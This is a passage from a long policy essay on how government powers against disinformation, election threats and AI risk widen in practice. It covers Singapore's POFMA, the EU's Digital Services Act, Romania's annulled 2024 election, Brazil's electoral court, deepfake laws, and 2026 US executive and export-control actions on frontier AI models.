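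*Murthy* also leaves a gap in accountability. People whose posts disappear need evidence that an official contacted the platform before a court will hear their case, but they rarely have it because the messages are private. The ruling is a sensible limit on speculative lawsuits. However, unless officials publish what they send, courts will largely be unable to review private pressure on platforms.

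### The board that lasted a few months

In late April 2022, the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. It described the board as an internal working group with no operational authority, meant to coordinate the department's existing work on subjects such as Russian propaganda and smugglers' lies to migrants while protecting free speech. It had explained little of this beforehand. Republicans and many commentators compared the board to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Its director, Nina Jankowicz, a researcher on Russian disinformation, received threats and abuse. Three weeks after the announcement, the department paused the board and Jankowicz resigned. In August, an advisory council concluded that the department did not need the board, and the department abolished it.

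The board had barely begun any work, and expanding its remit would have meant judging or reporting Americans' posts. In terms of the five-premise argument, the audience refused. The department had given a coordinating committee an alarming name and could not persuade the public that the danger justified it. Public anger stopped the visible body, which was probably the least powerful one involved, while the underlying work continued in other offices under plainer names.

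### Singapore: a broad law from the start

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), in force since October 2019, allows any minister to order a correction if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister considers action to be in the public interest. The public interest includes preventing a loss of confidence in the government. The official totals in the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 31 Mar 2026* (2026) cover 92 cases.

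| Order | What the recipient must do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | The author adds a notice and leaves the post up | 146 |
| Targeted correction direction | A platform sends a notice to users who saw the post | 39 |
| General correction direction | Platforms, newspapers or broadcasters carry a correction to all their users | 5 |
| Access blocking or disabling order | An internet provider or platform blocks a site or page in Singapore | 8 |
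| Stop communication direction | The author stops spreading the statement, for example by removing it | 0 |
| Disabling direction | A platform blocks the post in Singapore | 0 |
| Account restriction direction | A platform shuts out fake or automated accounts | 0 |

Ministers have also listed 25 websites and pages as repeat offenders, which must warn their readers and may not earn money from their content. Thirteen of those listings have expired.

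The figures support the government's claim that it uses the law with restraint. In nearly every case the original post stays online next to the official reply, which the Singapore law professor Eugene Tan compares to a right of reply. The list of recipients is less reassuring. Goh's analysis for The Straits Times, *Five years of Pofma* (2024), covers all 163 orders up to June 2024. The exiled dissident Alex Tan and his pages had received 27, the independent news site The Online Citizen and its successor 21, and the opposition politician Kenneth Jeyaretnam 12, together more than a third of the total. Covid-19 was the most common topic, with 44 orders, and officials issued 20 corrections during the 2020 election campaign.

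Three of the first four uses of Singapore's fake news law involved the opposition. The government called this a coincidence, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore defends fake news law, saying it’s a ‘coincidence’ that politicians targeted*. It might have been, since opposition figures may make more false claims about the government than its supporters do. The totals can't settle this because nobody has a list of the false statements that ministers chose to leave alone. Carol Soon, a researcher at Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies, told Goh that false claims are common online but that the government generally acts against prominent politicians and activists, which she took as recognition of their influence.

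In May 2020 Singapore's government used the law to correct a video about the law itself (Singapore Ministry of Law, *Issuance of Correction Directions*, 2020). Ministers were therefore ruling on whether a critic had accurately described their own power.

Recipients of an order can appeal, first to the minister and then to the High Court. One of 14 applications to cancel an order succeeded, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed*. In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the law and placed the burden of proof on the person who made the statement. A citizen must therefore prove a claim about the government even if the government holds the relevant records.

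POFMA did not need to expand much, because parliament made it broad from the start. The 2018 committee that prepared the way for it had studied *deliberate* falsehoods, but a minister can order a correction from someone who made an honest mistake. Use of the law's stronger tools has grown. Goh counted 20 targeted corrections by June 2024, and the official total was 39 by March 2026. That month the government also ordered The Online Citizen to pay for a correction in a printed newspaper. The ministry responsible, MDDI (2026), told parliament that 25 earlier directions had not changed the site's behaviour. It justified the law as protecting democracy, saying that falsehoods attack "the shared factual basis upon which debate can take place".

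It is also unclear whether POFMA works. In a survey of about 2,000 Singaporeans after the 2020 election, 39% were confident that rules like it had reduced false information online, 20% disagreed and 41% were neutral.

### Europe's crisis power and its Democracy Shield

The European Union was much more wary of the people who would hold its crisis power when it wrote the law. That power is in Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and it applies to the very largest of them. EU negotiators added the article in March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The draft let the European Commission, the EU's executive, declare a crisis alone and keep crisis measures in force with no time limit. According to DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach*, 38 civil society organisations objected.

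Their objections changed the text. Under the final version, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA*, the Commission can act only on the recommendation of a board of national regulators. It can require platforms to assess and reduce their contribution to a crisis, but the platforms choose the measures. The requirement lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more if the board agrees. The Commission must publish each decision, report to the board every month and report to the European Parliament every year.

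The weak point of Article 36 is its definition of a crisis, which covers any extraordinary circumstance that leads to a serious threat to public security or public health. The law's explanatory text lists "emerging conflicts" among the examples. Nothing in the article expressly bars a new decision on the same crisis after six months. There is no sign that the Commission has expanded the power through serial renewals or by using it against ordinary political unrest, and it does not appear to have used Article 36 at all. When protests over living costs in France turned violent in October 2026, the Commission urged platforms to deal with calls for violence and announced no formal proceeding, according to EconoTimes' *EU Defends Peaceful Protest in France, Urges Platforms to Curb Incitement*.

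European activity has instead grown through looser arrangements. Under a code of conduct on disinformation, platforms and fact-checkers run a rapid response system around elections. In March 2026 the Commission announced that the system would be used for Hungary's April election, until a week after the vote. Brussels Signal's *EC launches DSA crackdown on ‘disinformation’ ahead of Hungary elections* (2026) presented this as a power for Brussels to make platforms act, and quoted an observer who asked who was checking the posts and which ones came down. The article overstates that power, since the code is voluntary and the platforms decide, but the observer's question is a good one. Refusing to take part still carries some risk, because following the code helps a platform show that it complies with the Digital Services Act, under which fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

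In November 2025 the European Commission presented a wider plan, the *European Democracy Shield* (2025). The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had campaigned for it by warning that "the core tenets of our democracy are under attack" (Quaritsch, 2025). The plan includes a protocol for handling major incidents on platforms, a network of fact-checkers and a European Centre for Democratic Resilience. It treats foreign manipulation and disinformation together throughout, so the Centre's subject includes domestic falsehoods.

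Critics disagree about whether the Shield is dangerous or weak. *EU Rolls Out ‘Democracy Shield’ Initiative to Enforce Censorship Laws*, from the American campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, calls the Digital Services Act a "draconian online censorship regime" and expects the new protocol to speed up removals. Jahangir (2025), in *EU’s Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination With Tech Firms Over Enforcement*, found "much fanfare but limited firepower". The record so far favours Jahangir. According to the European Commission's *European Centre for Democratic Resilience*, all 27 member states take part in the Centre, which held regular meetings, a workshop and two training courses in its first year. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading design and poor transparency rather than a failure to remove posts.

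Some legislators want the Centre to have more power. A draft report in January 2026 called for it to take operational responsibility for the relevant EU instruments, according to the European Parliament's *European Democracy Shield (EDS)*, and in June a committee backed stronger tools by 20 votes to 9. Taking on operational responsibility would expand the Centre's role beyond sharing information within two years of its creation. But elected members have proposed this change in public, and the Commission has not adopted it.

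The Commission is less consistently open about its own work. It did not publish the full decision when it fined X. The US House of Representatives published it as part of a campaign against European regulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*. Publishing its reasoning would be the easiest way for an authority to answer the charge that it is a censor.

### After January 2025: the alarm about censorship

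On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order against federal censorship that required the attorney general to investigate the previous administration's conduct. The Department of Homeland Security placed on leave CISA staff who had worked on election disinformation. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the small office that had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, accusing it of silencing Americans. The closure reduced what the government could do, so people who believed the accusation had good reason to welcome it.

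The administration also used the accusations to justify new action. The same month, Trump signed a memorandum that called Krebs's conduct at CISA censorship, withdrew his security clearance and ordered an investigation into him. ASIS International reports that Darren Beattie, a political appointee at the State Department, obtained access to current and former employees' email accounts to look for evidence that they had censored conservatives. A letter to Rubio released by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2025) called the underlying charge a "baseless conspiracy theory" and warned that publishing employees' personal details would put them at risk.

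In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States for allegedly pressing American platforms to censor. They included Thierry Breton, who had championed the Digital Services Act as a European commissioner, and the head of the Global Disinformation Index. Immigration law gives the secretary of state wide discretion to bar foreigners, so the five had little chance to contest the finding. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on X. A federal judge blocked the demand in August 2025, finding that it was probably retaliation.

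The administration's best defence, that investigating officials who may have broken the law is accountability and opening their files is transparency, would be persuasive if someone independent had weighed the evidence. In Krebs's case the president announced the offence and then ordered the inquiry. The pattern fits securitization quite well, with free speech presented as in mortal danger from people who study or report falsehoods. Alarms about disinformation and about censorship can therefore both enlarge power. In these cases, the first led to new offices and permanent staff, while the second mostly led to new uses of existing powers over clearances, visas and investigations, which required no vote.

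In March 2026 the Justice Department settled *Murthy* with a consent decree, a court-approved agreement between the parties. It binds only the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA, and protects only the plaintiffs' own speech on five platforms. It bars threats but still lets officials tell a platform that a post is false. The Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory* presents it as a bar on using the "Biden Administration's censorship regime", but the decree contains no admission that such a regime existed. DiResta argues that by then both sides wanted the same outcome, so neither had a reason to test the allegations.

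The Daily Wire settlement, reached a month later, goes further. It bars the State Department until the end of January 2036 from funding or promoting tools meant to suppress or fact-check the lawful speech of Americans or American media. The department must also send yearly compliance letters to the news sites that sued, and those sites can trigger an investigation and go back to court. Work against foreign threats remains lawful, though any official who does it now risks a dispute with the sites. The decree has a sensible aim and an end date, but it would also bind at least one later administration to terms that nobody contested in court, and such agreements can be as hard to undo as the offices they are meant to restrain.

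### What AI adds

Official monitoring now extends to synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. The Democracy Shield promises support for tools that detect deepfakes of politicians. In November 2026 the European Commission published draft revisions to its election guidelines, summarised in its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines*. Under the draft, platforms should label deepfakes, keep the labels on when users share them, quickly take down illegal deepfakes of candidates, and report on their work within 30 days of a vote. The Commission calls the guidelines "content-neutral" and says they do not ask platforms to delete lawful material. It gave the public two weeks to comment.

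In one way, the authenticity of recordings is a better subject for a mandate than disinformation. Whether a recording is genuine is a narrower question than whether a claim is true, and the answer usually does not depend on the government's opinion. A body that could rule only on authenticity would have much less room to take sides.

It may still be hard to tell whether a video is fake. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine videos, and that 500 of the 100,000 videos posted about an election are fake. It will flag 475 fakes and 1,990 genuine videos, so about four in five of its flags will be wrong. Real detectors also tend to do worse on material from new AI systems than on the examples used to train them. A wrong label matters most when a genuine recording embarrasses someone in power a few days before a vote. Officials who rely on detectors should therefore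 publish the error rates, have a person check each flag before anyone acts on it, and give whoever posted the video a fast appeal to someone outside the government.

Whether a video is authentic also does not settle what officials should do about it. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, a deepfake showed the former president Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsing candidates. Few viewers can have thought it was genuine. Soon used this example to ask Goh when such a video stops being creative and becomes deceptive, which POFMA does not specify. An official who has to decide must again judge political speech, and the pressure to do so grows when a court or an electoral commission must decide whether fakes have spoiled a vote.

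## Militant democracy: restricting rights to protect elections

Courts and electoral commissions can go further than officials who forward false posts to a platform, and intervene in the election itself by barring a candidate, deleting campaign material or cancelling a vote. The usual justification is militant democracy, the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political rights of those who would use them to destroy it. Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who moved to the United States after losing his university post when the Nazis took power, made the classic case for it in 1937.

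### Loewenstein's argument

In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, Loewenstein (1937) described a Europe in which dictatorships and authoritarian governments outnumbered constitutional ones.

1. Fascism is a technique for gaining and holding power, with no real programme. It works by stirring up emotion through propaganda, uniforms and private armies.
2. The technique succeeds because democracies permit it. Fascists use free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament to make democratic government unworkable.
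3. A democracy cannot reply with emotional appeals of its own, because constitutional government can appeal only to reason.
4. Laws cannot suppress an idea for long, but they can defeat a technique by forbidding each of its devices.
5. Democracies are in effect at war with fascism, and in the First World War they suspended constitutional principles for a time in order to survive.

He concluded that democracies must defend themselves "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

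Much of the argument depends on the first step. Loewenstein admitted that Bismarck's ban on socialist organisations had failed to stop German socialism, and he explained the failure by saying that socialism was an idea. But the Nazis also had ideas, above all about race, and acted on them consistently. The second step is stronger, since Hitler did use elections and parliament to reach office. However, the Weimar Republic also had sweeping emergency powers, and Hitler's government used those powers to destroy it. In the fifth step, Loewenstein compares fascism to a war but doesn't explain how anyone would know that the war had ended.

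As evidence, Loewenstein pointed out that fascism had not got out of control in any democracy that had passed laws against it. That is a weak test, because a parliament able to pass such laws still had a majority opposed to fascism.

In the second part of the article he sorted these laws into 14 groups. Some are hard to object to, such as bans on private armies. Others made it a crime to spread false rumours or to offend the dignity of the authorities. He also wanted every democracy at war with fascism to have a special political police. When a law allowed a ban on subversive parties, the government usually decided which parties were subversive, and only some countries allowed an appeal to a court.

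### Who decides who the enemy is

The standard objection to militant democracy is that whoever decides who counts as an enemy of democracy gains power over elections. Loewenstein's own survey includes an example, a law the Swiss government proposed in 1936 that named only the Communist Party as dangerous and would have punished even reasoned criticism of the army. He thought the ministers behind it might lean towards fascism.

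Estonia is a worse case. Loewenstein counted it as a democracy, with some reservations, and cited its constitutional reform as one way to strengthen democracy. In March 1934 its head of government, Konstantin Päts, had declared an emergency, arrested the leaders of a far-right movement that was likely to do well in the coming elections, and called the elections off. He stayed in power until the Soviet occupation of 1940. The movement may well have been a danger to democracy, but Päts was also one of its rivals for office.

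Later critics have traced such abuses to the doctrine itself. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, finds that Loewenstein's model contains a kind of conservatism that can harm democracy. The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* points out that Loewenstein never gave the doctrine a systematic moral justification. In an essay summarised in e-flux Conversations' *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US*, the historian Udi Greenberg connects the doctrine with the American government's detention of Japanese Americans and thousands of Latin Americans during the Second World War.

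West Germany's 1949 constitution deals with part of the objection by separating the accuser from the judge. The government or either chamber of parliament can ask for a party ban, but only the Constitutional Court can impose one. The court has banned two parties, in 1952 and 1956. In 2017 it refused to ban the neo-Nazi NPD because, although the party's aims were unconstitutional, the party had no realistic chance of achieving them.

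The German rules also show how militant democracy differs from securitization. A country can adopt militant democracy as a standing legal doctrine in quiet times and apply it decades later without anyone claiming the matter is urgent. Loewenstein's article, with its talk of a state of siege, was a securitizing move in support of the doctrine.

Ordinary election law, by contrast, applies spending limits and labelling rules to every campaign whatever its aims, and the penalty is usually a fine. The three can be hard to keep apart in practice. In Romania, a court responded to a breach of ordinary campaign rules by cancelling a presidential election two days before the runoff.

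### Romania cancels an election

Călin Georgescu, a nationalist running as an independent, had averaged about 5% in polls for Romania's presidential election, according to OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024). On 24 November 2024 he won the first round with 22.94% of the vote. He was due to face Elena Lasconi, a liberal mayor, in the runoff on 8 December.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) describes what happened next. On 28 November the national defence council announced that one candidate had received preferential treatment on TikTok, where his material did not carry the required election labels. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes behind the council's announcement. On 6 December the Constitutional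 Court unanimously annulled the whole election and extended Iohannis's term until a new president took the oath. But he resigned in February 2025, and an interim president served until after the repeat election.

The notes came from the interior ministry's internal protection department, the domestic and foreign intelligence services, and the state's telecommunications service, according to *Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025). PISM (2024), a Polish research institute, reports that TikTok accounts with more than 8 million followers were used to support Georgescu, and that about 85,000 cyberattacks on the election's computer systems all failed. The notes also mentioned suspicious payments and interference by a foreign state (Verfassungsblog, 2024). Nobody showed that officials had miscounted ballots.

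The public could read the intelligence services' conclusions but had little means of checking them. The court relied on them to find that Georgescu had benefited from unlabelled promotion and from the manipulative use of digital technology and AI. It also found that he had declared no campaign spending, which was implausible for a campaign of that size. AI was prominent in the court's reasoning, but no AI-made fake appears in the European court's summary of the ruling.

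Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled the presidential election on its own initiative, after the deadline for complaints about the first round had passed. Romanian law has a detailed procedure for cancelling an election at a competitor's request, but the court relied on its general duty to oversee the election. Georgescu complained that he had no chance to answer the accusations, and the decision was final.

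The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked for the view of the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law. The commission set out general standards and declined to judge the Romanian case. Its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) treats cancellation as a last resort, for irregularities serious enough that they may have changed the outcome. It does not require proof that they did, which would be nearly impossible to obtain for an online campaign. But a court that acts on its own initiative has to show why it is convinced, and the affected candidates must be able to submit evidence and arguments. The commission also thinks the law should clearly regulate a court's power to act without a complaint and limit it to exceptional circumstances.

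The commission's standards on grounds for annulment and on evidence matter especially for AI. It doubts that the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulling an election, since most political claims are protected opinion. Undeclared funding is a better ground, but a judge must first establish that the online support belonged to the candidate's campaign. A court may use classified intelligence only as context, not as the sole basis for its decision. Its reasons must identify the violations and the evidence precisely enough for others to check them.

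The Romanian rights group APADOR-CH's *Venice Commission* concludes that the annulment violated several of these standards. The commission itself did not go that far, but the court gave Georgescu no hearing and relied on intelligence notes, both of which are hard to reconcile with the standards.

The European Court of Human Rights then rejected Georgescu's case without ruling on its merits. The right to free elections in the European Convention covers the choice of a legislature, and the court found that Romania's president is not part of the legislature. It also held that the Convention's fair-trial guarantee does not cover disputes over the right to stand for office. Therefore, no court outside Romania has examined whether the evidence justified the decision.

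Later findings have complicated the case. In December 2024 the investigative site Snoop reported that tax officials had traced one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which said it had ordered something different. The party considered the annulment necessary, according to PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*. TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign, according to documents that the US House Judiciary Committee published in 2026. In September 2025 Romanian prosecutors described a Russian online campaign against the country. They also charged Georgescu over an alleged plan for violent unrest after the annulment, which he denies. That charge does not show that anyone distorted the vote, because it concerns what happened afterwards.

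The explanation for the annulment has also shifted. Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election in May 2025, said in November 2026 that the court annulled the vote because of undeclared spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, *Nicușor Dan*, 2026). That fits the text of the ruling, yet the report he had promised on the annulment will now cover two decades of Russian hybrid action (Popescu and Vochin, *Surpriză de la Nicușor Dan*, 2026). The court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, says the decision drew the world's attention to the risks of digital technology and AI (Ilie, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*, 2026). On the second anniversary of the annulment, there was still no official report (Digi24, *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport*, 2026). Prosecutors had opened a criminal case about the annulment after 600 complaints (Marin,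 *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*, 2026).

The court had a stronger case than its critics allow. A candidate who declares no spending while a costly campaign runs for him has probably broken the law. The runoff was two days away, and removing a president once elected would have been much harder. Romania also held a new election within six months. George Simion, a nationalist who had backed Georgescu, was free to run, and he lost to Dan in a race either could have won. On that evidence, the court did not use its power to keep one political camp in office.

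But the court's critics include people who had no reason to favour Georgescu. Lasconi, who might have beaten him, called the decision illegal. In the interview *Fost președinte CCR* (Novacovici and Hera, 2026), Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the court, calls the decision a black stain on its history. Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu, who had been eliminated in the first round by fewer than 3,000 votes, supported the annulment. In March 2025 the electoral bureau barred Georgescu from the repeat election, and the court upheld the ban. The Venice Commission had found in 2009 that most of its member states did not exclude candidates whose violations had led to an annulment.

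The critics are right about the procedure. The court could have postponed the runoff by a few weeks, heard Georgescu and examined the payments, and then annulled the vote if the evidence justified it. Postponement would also have had drawbacks, and the court might have needed a firmer legal basis for it. Of the five premises about entrenched authority, the fourth is largely false here, because the court did not keep control of the election. The fifth is much closer to being true, because nobody outside the court could correct its decision.

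### Brazil: one judge, several roles

In Brazil, judges have standing power over campaign speech. The Superior Electoral Court runs elections, writes detailed rules for them and judges disputes under those rules. Three of its seven judges also sit on the Supreme Court.

In March 2019 Dias Toffoli, president of Brazil's Supreme Court, opened an inquiry into false news and threats against the court's justices. Prosecutors had not asked for it, and Toffoli put Justice Alexandre de Moraes in charge without the usual random draw. A month later Moraes ordered a magazine to take down an article about Toffoli, then withdrew the order within days after an outcry. The prosecutor general tried to close the inquiry and Moraes refused. In 2020 the full court upheld the inquiry by 10 votes to 1, and it was still open more than six years after it began.

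In August 2022 Moraes also became president of the electoral court. That October, ten days before the runoff between President Jair Bolsonaro and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the court adopted a resolution on false content. Once the full court had ruled against a post, the court's president could order the removal of identical copies without a new complaint. Platforms had two hours to comply, or one hour around election day, and faced fines of at least 100,000 reais for each hour of delay.

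The rule was sensible in part, because copies of a false post spread much faster than judges can hear separate cases, and the president could extend only rulings that the full court had already made. But the resolution covered claims that were "seriously decontextualised" as well as false ones, which leaves much to judgment. On the day it adopted the resolution, the court upheld an order delaying an unreleased documentary about the 2018 stabbing of Bolsonaro until after the vote.

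In February 2024 the electoral court banned all deepfakes from campaigns, including those that flatter a candidate and those made with the consent of the person shown. Campaigns must label other AI-made material. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the right to run or, after winning, lose office. Platforms can be liable if they do not promptly remove certain kinds of content.

The threat to Brazilian democracy was real. Bolsonaro had spent years claiming without evidence that the voting machines were open to fraud. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. In a related inquiry, also under Moraes, police found draft decrees for overturning the election result and a plan to kill Lula, his running mate and Moraes himself. In September 2025 a panel of five Supreme Court justices voted 4 to 1 to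 convict Bolsonaro of leading an attempted coup, and he was sentenced to 27 years and three months in prison. Moraes led the case and sat on the panel.

Moraes's defenders argue that waiting for the prosecutors would have meant doing nothing. Augusto Aras, the prosecutor general from 2019 to 2023, was Bolsonaro's choice and seldom acted against him. This is a good reason to let a court start an inquiry when prosecutors will not, but not to have an intended victim supervise the investigation and then help judge the accused, when the court had other justices. Messages leaked in 2024 showed Moraes's Supreme Court staff informally asking the electoral court's disinformation unit for reports to use in his inquiries. He said that everything had been properly documented.

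Brazil is probably the best modern case for Loewenstein's argument, because people who had lost an election did try to overturn it by force. It also shows that being right about a threat does not settle who should hold the power to fight it. If the judge had been chosen at random, the police could still have found the same documents, and Bolsonaro's supporters would have had less reason to dismiss the verdict as revenge.

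### Laws against election deepfakes

Laws aimed only at AI fakes seem much milder than bans on parties or candidates, because they restrict only a kind of material. Their effect still depends on how they define a fake and who can have one removed.

California passed two such laws in September 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom had called for a ban in July, after Elon Musk shared a parody advertisement by the YouTube creator Christopher Kohls that mocked Kamala Harris using an AI imitation of her voice. The first, AB 2839, applied to people who distribute deceptive content. The legislature passed it as an urgency measure, so it took effect as soon as Newsom signed it. The second, AB 2655, gave large platforms 72 hours to act on reports of such content.

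Kohls sued the day Newsom signed the laws, and Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 15 days later, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Because the law restricted political speech based on its content, the state had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive means of protecting elections. Mendez thought that critics could answer most fakes with their own speech, and that defamation and fraud laws already dealt with some of the harm. In 2025 he struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He therefore did not have to decide whether AB 2655 also violated free speech.

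AB 2839 can be compared with the Minnesota ban that an appeals court left in force in January 2026, with Vermont's labelling rule, and with South Korea's ban, which took effect in January 2024.

| | California AB 2839 | Minnesota | Vermont | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Deceptive content about candidates, election officials or voting equipment | Realistic fakes made without the person's consent and meant to harm a candidate or sway the vote | Deceptive AI-made media about a candidate, if it has no label | Any realistic AI-made material used for campaigning |
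| Period | 120 days before the vote, and for some content 60 days after | 90 days before a party convention, and once absentee voting begins | 90 days before the vote | 90 days before the vote |
| Satire | Only with a very large label | No express exemption | Exempt | No express exemption |
| Who can act | Candidates, officials and anyone who received the content, through a court | Prosecutors, the person shown and injured candidates, through a court | Prosecutors, through a court | Election commissions, directly to platforms, and prosecutors |
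| Heaviest ordinary penalty | Damages and a court order | Jail, and loss of office for a guilty candidate | A fine of $1,000 | Seven years in prison |

Minnesota's penalties are harsh, but its law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would take for real. When Kohls challenged this law too, a federal judge held that he could not sue because it did not cover his labelled parodies. California's lawmakers instead based their test on whether content was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, which good satire often does.

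South Korea's definition does not require deception. A campaign may not use a realistic AI video of its own candidate in the final 90 days, even with consent and a clear label. In 2022 Yoon Suk-yeol's presidential campaign used an AI double called "AI Yoon" to answer voters' questions, which would now be a crime in that period. The ban is at least simple to apply, since officials need not judge whether a video is misleading or whom it helps. An election commission can order a platform to remove a post, and the platform must comply without delay. The person who posted it has three days to object, but only to the commission that ordered the removal. Officials identified 129 violations in the first three weeks.

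Removal orders from a commission are faster than a lawsuit, and a faked video posted two days before a vote may do its damage before a judge considers the case. But wrongly removing a genuine video does equal damage. California's case moved quickly because Kohls sued at once, whereas Minnesota's law had been in force for more than two years when the appeals court ruled.

### Four conditions for restricting an election

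Together, these cases suggest four conditions that a restriction on political rights meant to protect an election should meet. A label can meet them more easily than a cancelled vote can, and courts should apply them more strictly the more a measure takes away from voters.

The authority should disclose its evidence in enough detail for the accused and outside experts to test it. When intelligence services have to protect a source, they can usually release account data, payment records or the platform's own findings instead. If they can release nothing, the evidence may justify an investigation or a public warning, but not cancelling an election.

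Someone other than the accuser, the target or a rival should decide. Germany does this for party bans, and Vermont does so by leaving penalties to the courts. Brazil's Supreme Court did not when Moraes investigated and judged people who had threatened him and his colleagues. In Romania the judges were formally separate from the intelligence services, but they adopted the services' account without hearing the other side.

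The measure should also be the least restrictive one that would work. Labelling a video is milder than removing it, and briefly postponing an election is milder than annulling it. South Korea's ban on labelled videos made with consent is hard to defend on this condition, because those videos deceive nobody. Labels do disappear when people copy a video, as the ban's supporters can reply, but requiring platforms to preserve labels would solve much of that problem.

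Finally, the person affected needs to be able to appeal to a body that did not make the original decision, and to win that appeal before the vote. Appeals over removed posts must be decided within hours or days. When a country's highest court makes the decision, there may be no higher body to appeal to, so the court has to hear the person before it rules.

Norway has written a rule for such a crisis in advance. Under a 2022 constitutional amendment described by the Venice Commission, two-thirds of parliament can order a new election if something extraordinary, such as a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign, has prevented a significant part of the electorate from voting. The two-thirds requirement makes it hard for one party to use the power against another. Because the rule applies only when people could not vote, parliament does not have to decide whether those who did vote were misled.

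## How AI-risk mandates have widened in practice

When Romania's court cancelled an election, the public knew the same day. Growth in a government's power over AI companies can be much harder to notice, because officials can expand that power through a private letter, a request to delay a product or a classified test. The American government used all three in the summer of 2026. Judging whether its mandate grew requires a fixed way to compare the power officials started with and the power they later used.

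### A measure of mandate expansion

One workable way to measure how far a mandate has widened is to compare five of its features on the day officials received it and on a later day. The purpose is the danger or goal that justifies the power. The targets are the people, companies or products officials can act against, and the tools are what officials can do to them. Secrecy is how much of the rules, evidence and decisions outsiders cannot see. Duration covers when the power ends and who would have to act to extend it.

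For each feature, the observer notes whether it widened, narrowed or stayed the same, and cites the document or event that shows it. Adding the answers into a score would be misleading, because one new tool, such as the power to take a product off the market, can matter more than the other four features together. Secrecy is on the list because it hides growth in the other features. It also helps to note who approved each change. Congress voted to extend the Global Engagement Center's work to propaganda by foreign states, but CISA began dealing with Americans' posts about elections without a vote.

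How much federal authority over AI appears to have grown depends on the starting date. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI. In May 2025 his administration withdrew a Biden rule that would have put export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy. Federal authority over frontier models was therefore unusually small in mid-2025, and growth measured from then looks larger. A fairer baseline is 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, because the administration wrote that mandate for itself.

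### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht traces the White House's response partly to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had become alarmed about hacking after hearing from small banks. An early draft of the order, which Gizmodo obtained, would have given the government access to new models for up to 90 days before their wider release. Trump abruptly decided not to sign that draft, and the version he did sign cut this to 30 days.

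Under the order the White House published, the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models". The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement. Officials share the results of the classified tests with developers "as appropriate".

Besides offering early access, a developer can ask whether a model under development meets the threshold, and can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that receive it before everyone else. Banks and power companies can use a model that finds weaknesses in software to protect their systems, so officials gained a say in who gets a scarce defensive tool first.

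The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and warns that its voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum telling the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA therefore examines models that its own employees want to use, which gives it both expertise that few other bodies have and an interest in what happens to the models.

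A commentary in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have gone further, because a compulsory permit system needs a statute behind it, the order named none, and courts would have stopped any attempt to impose such a system. But the Commerce Department thought the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already gave it the authority it needed, and it used that act ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable

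Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

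Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had regularly sent them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the Anthropic letter as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

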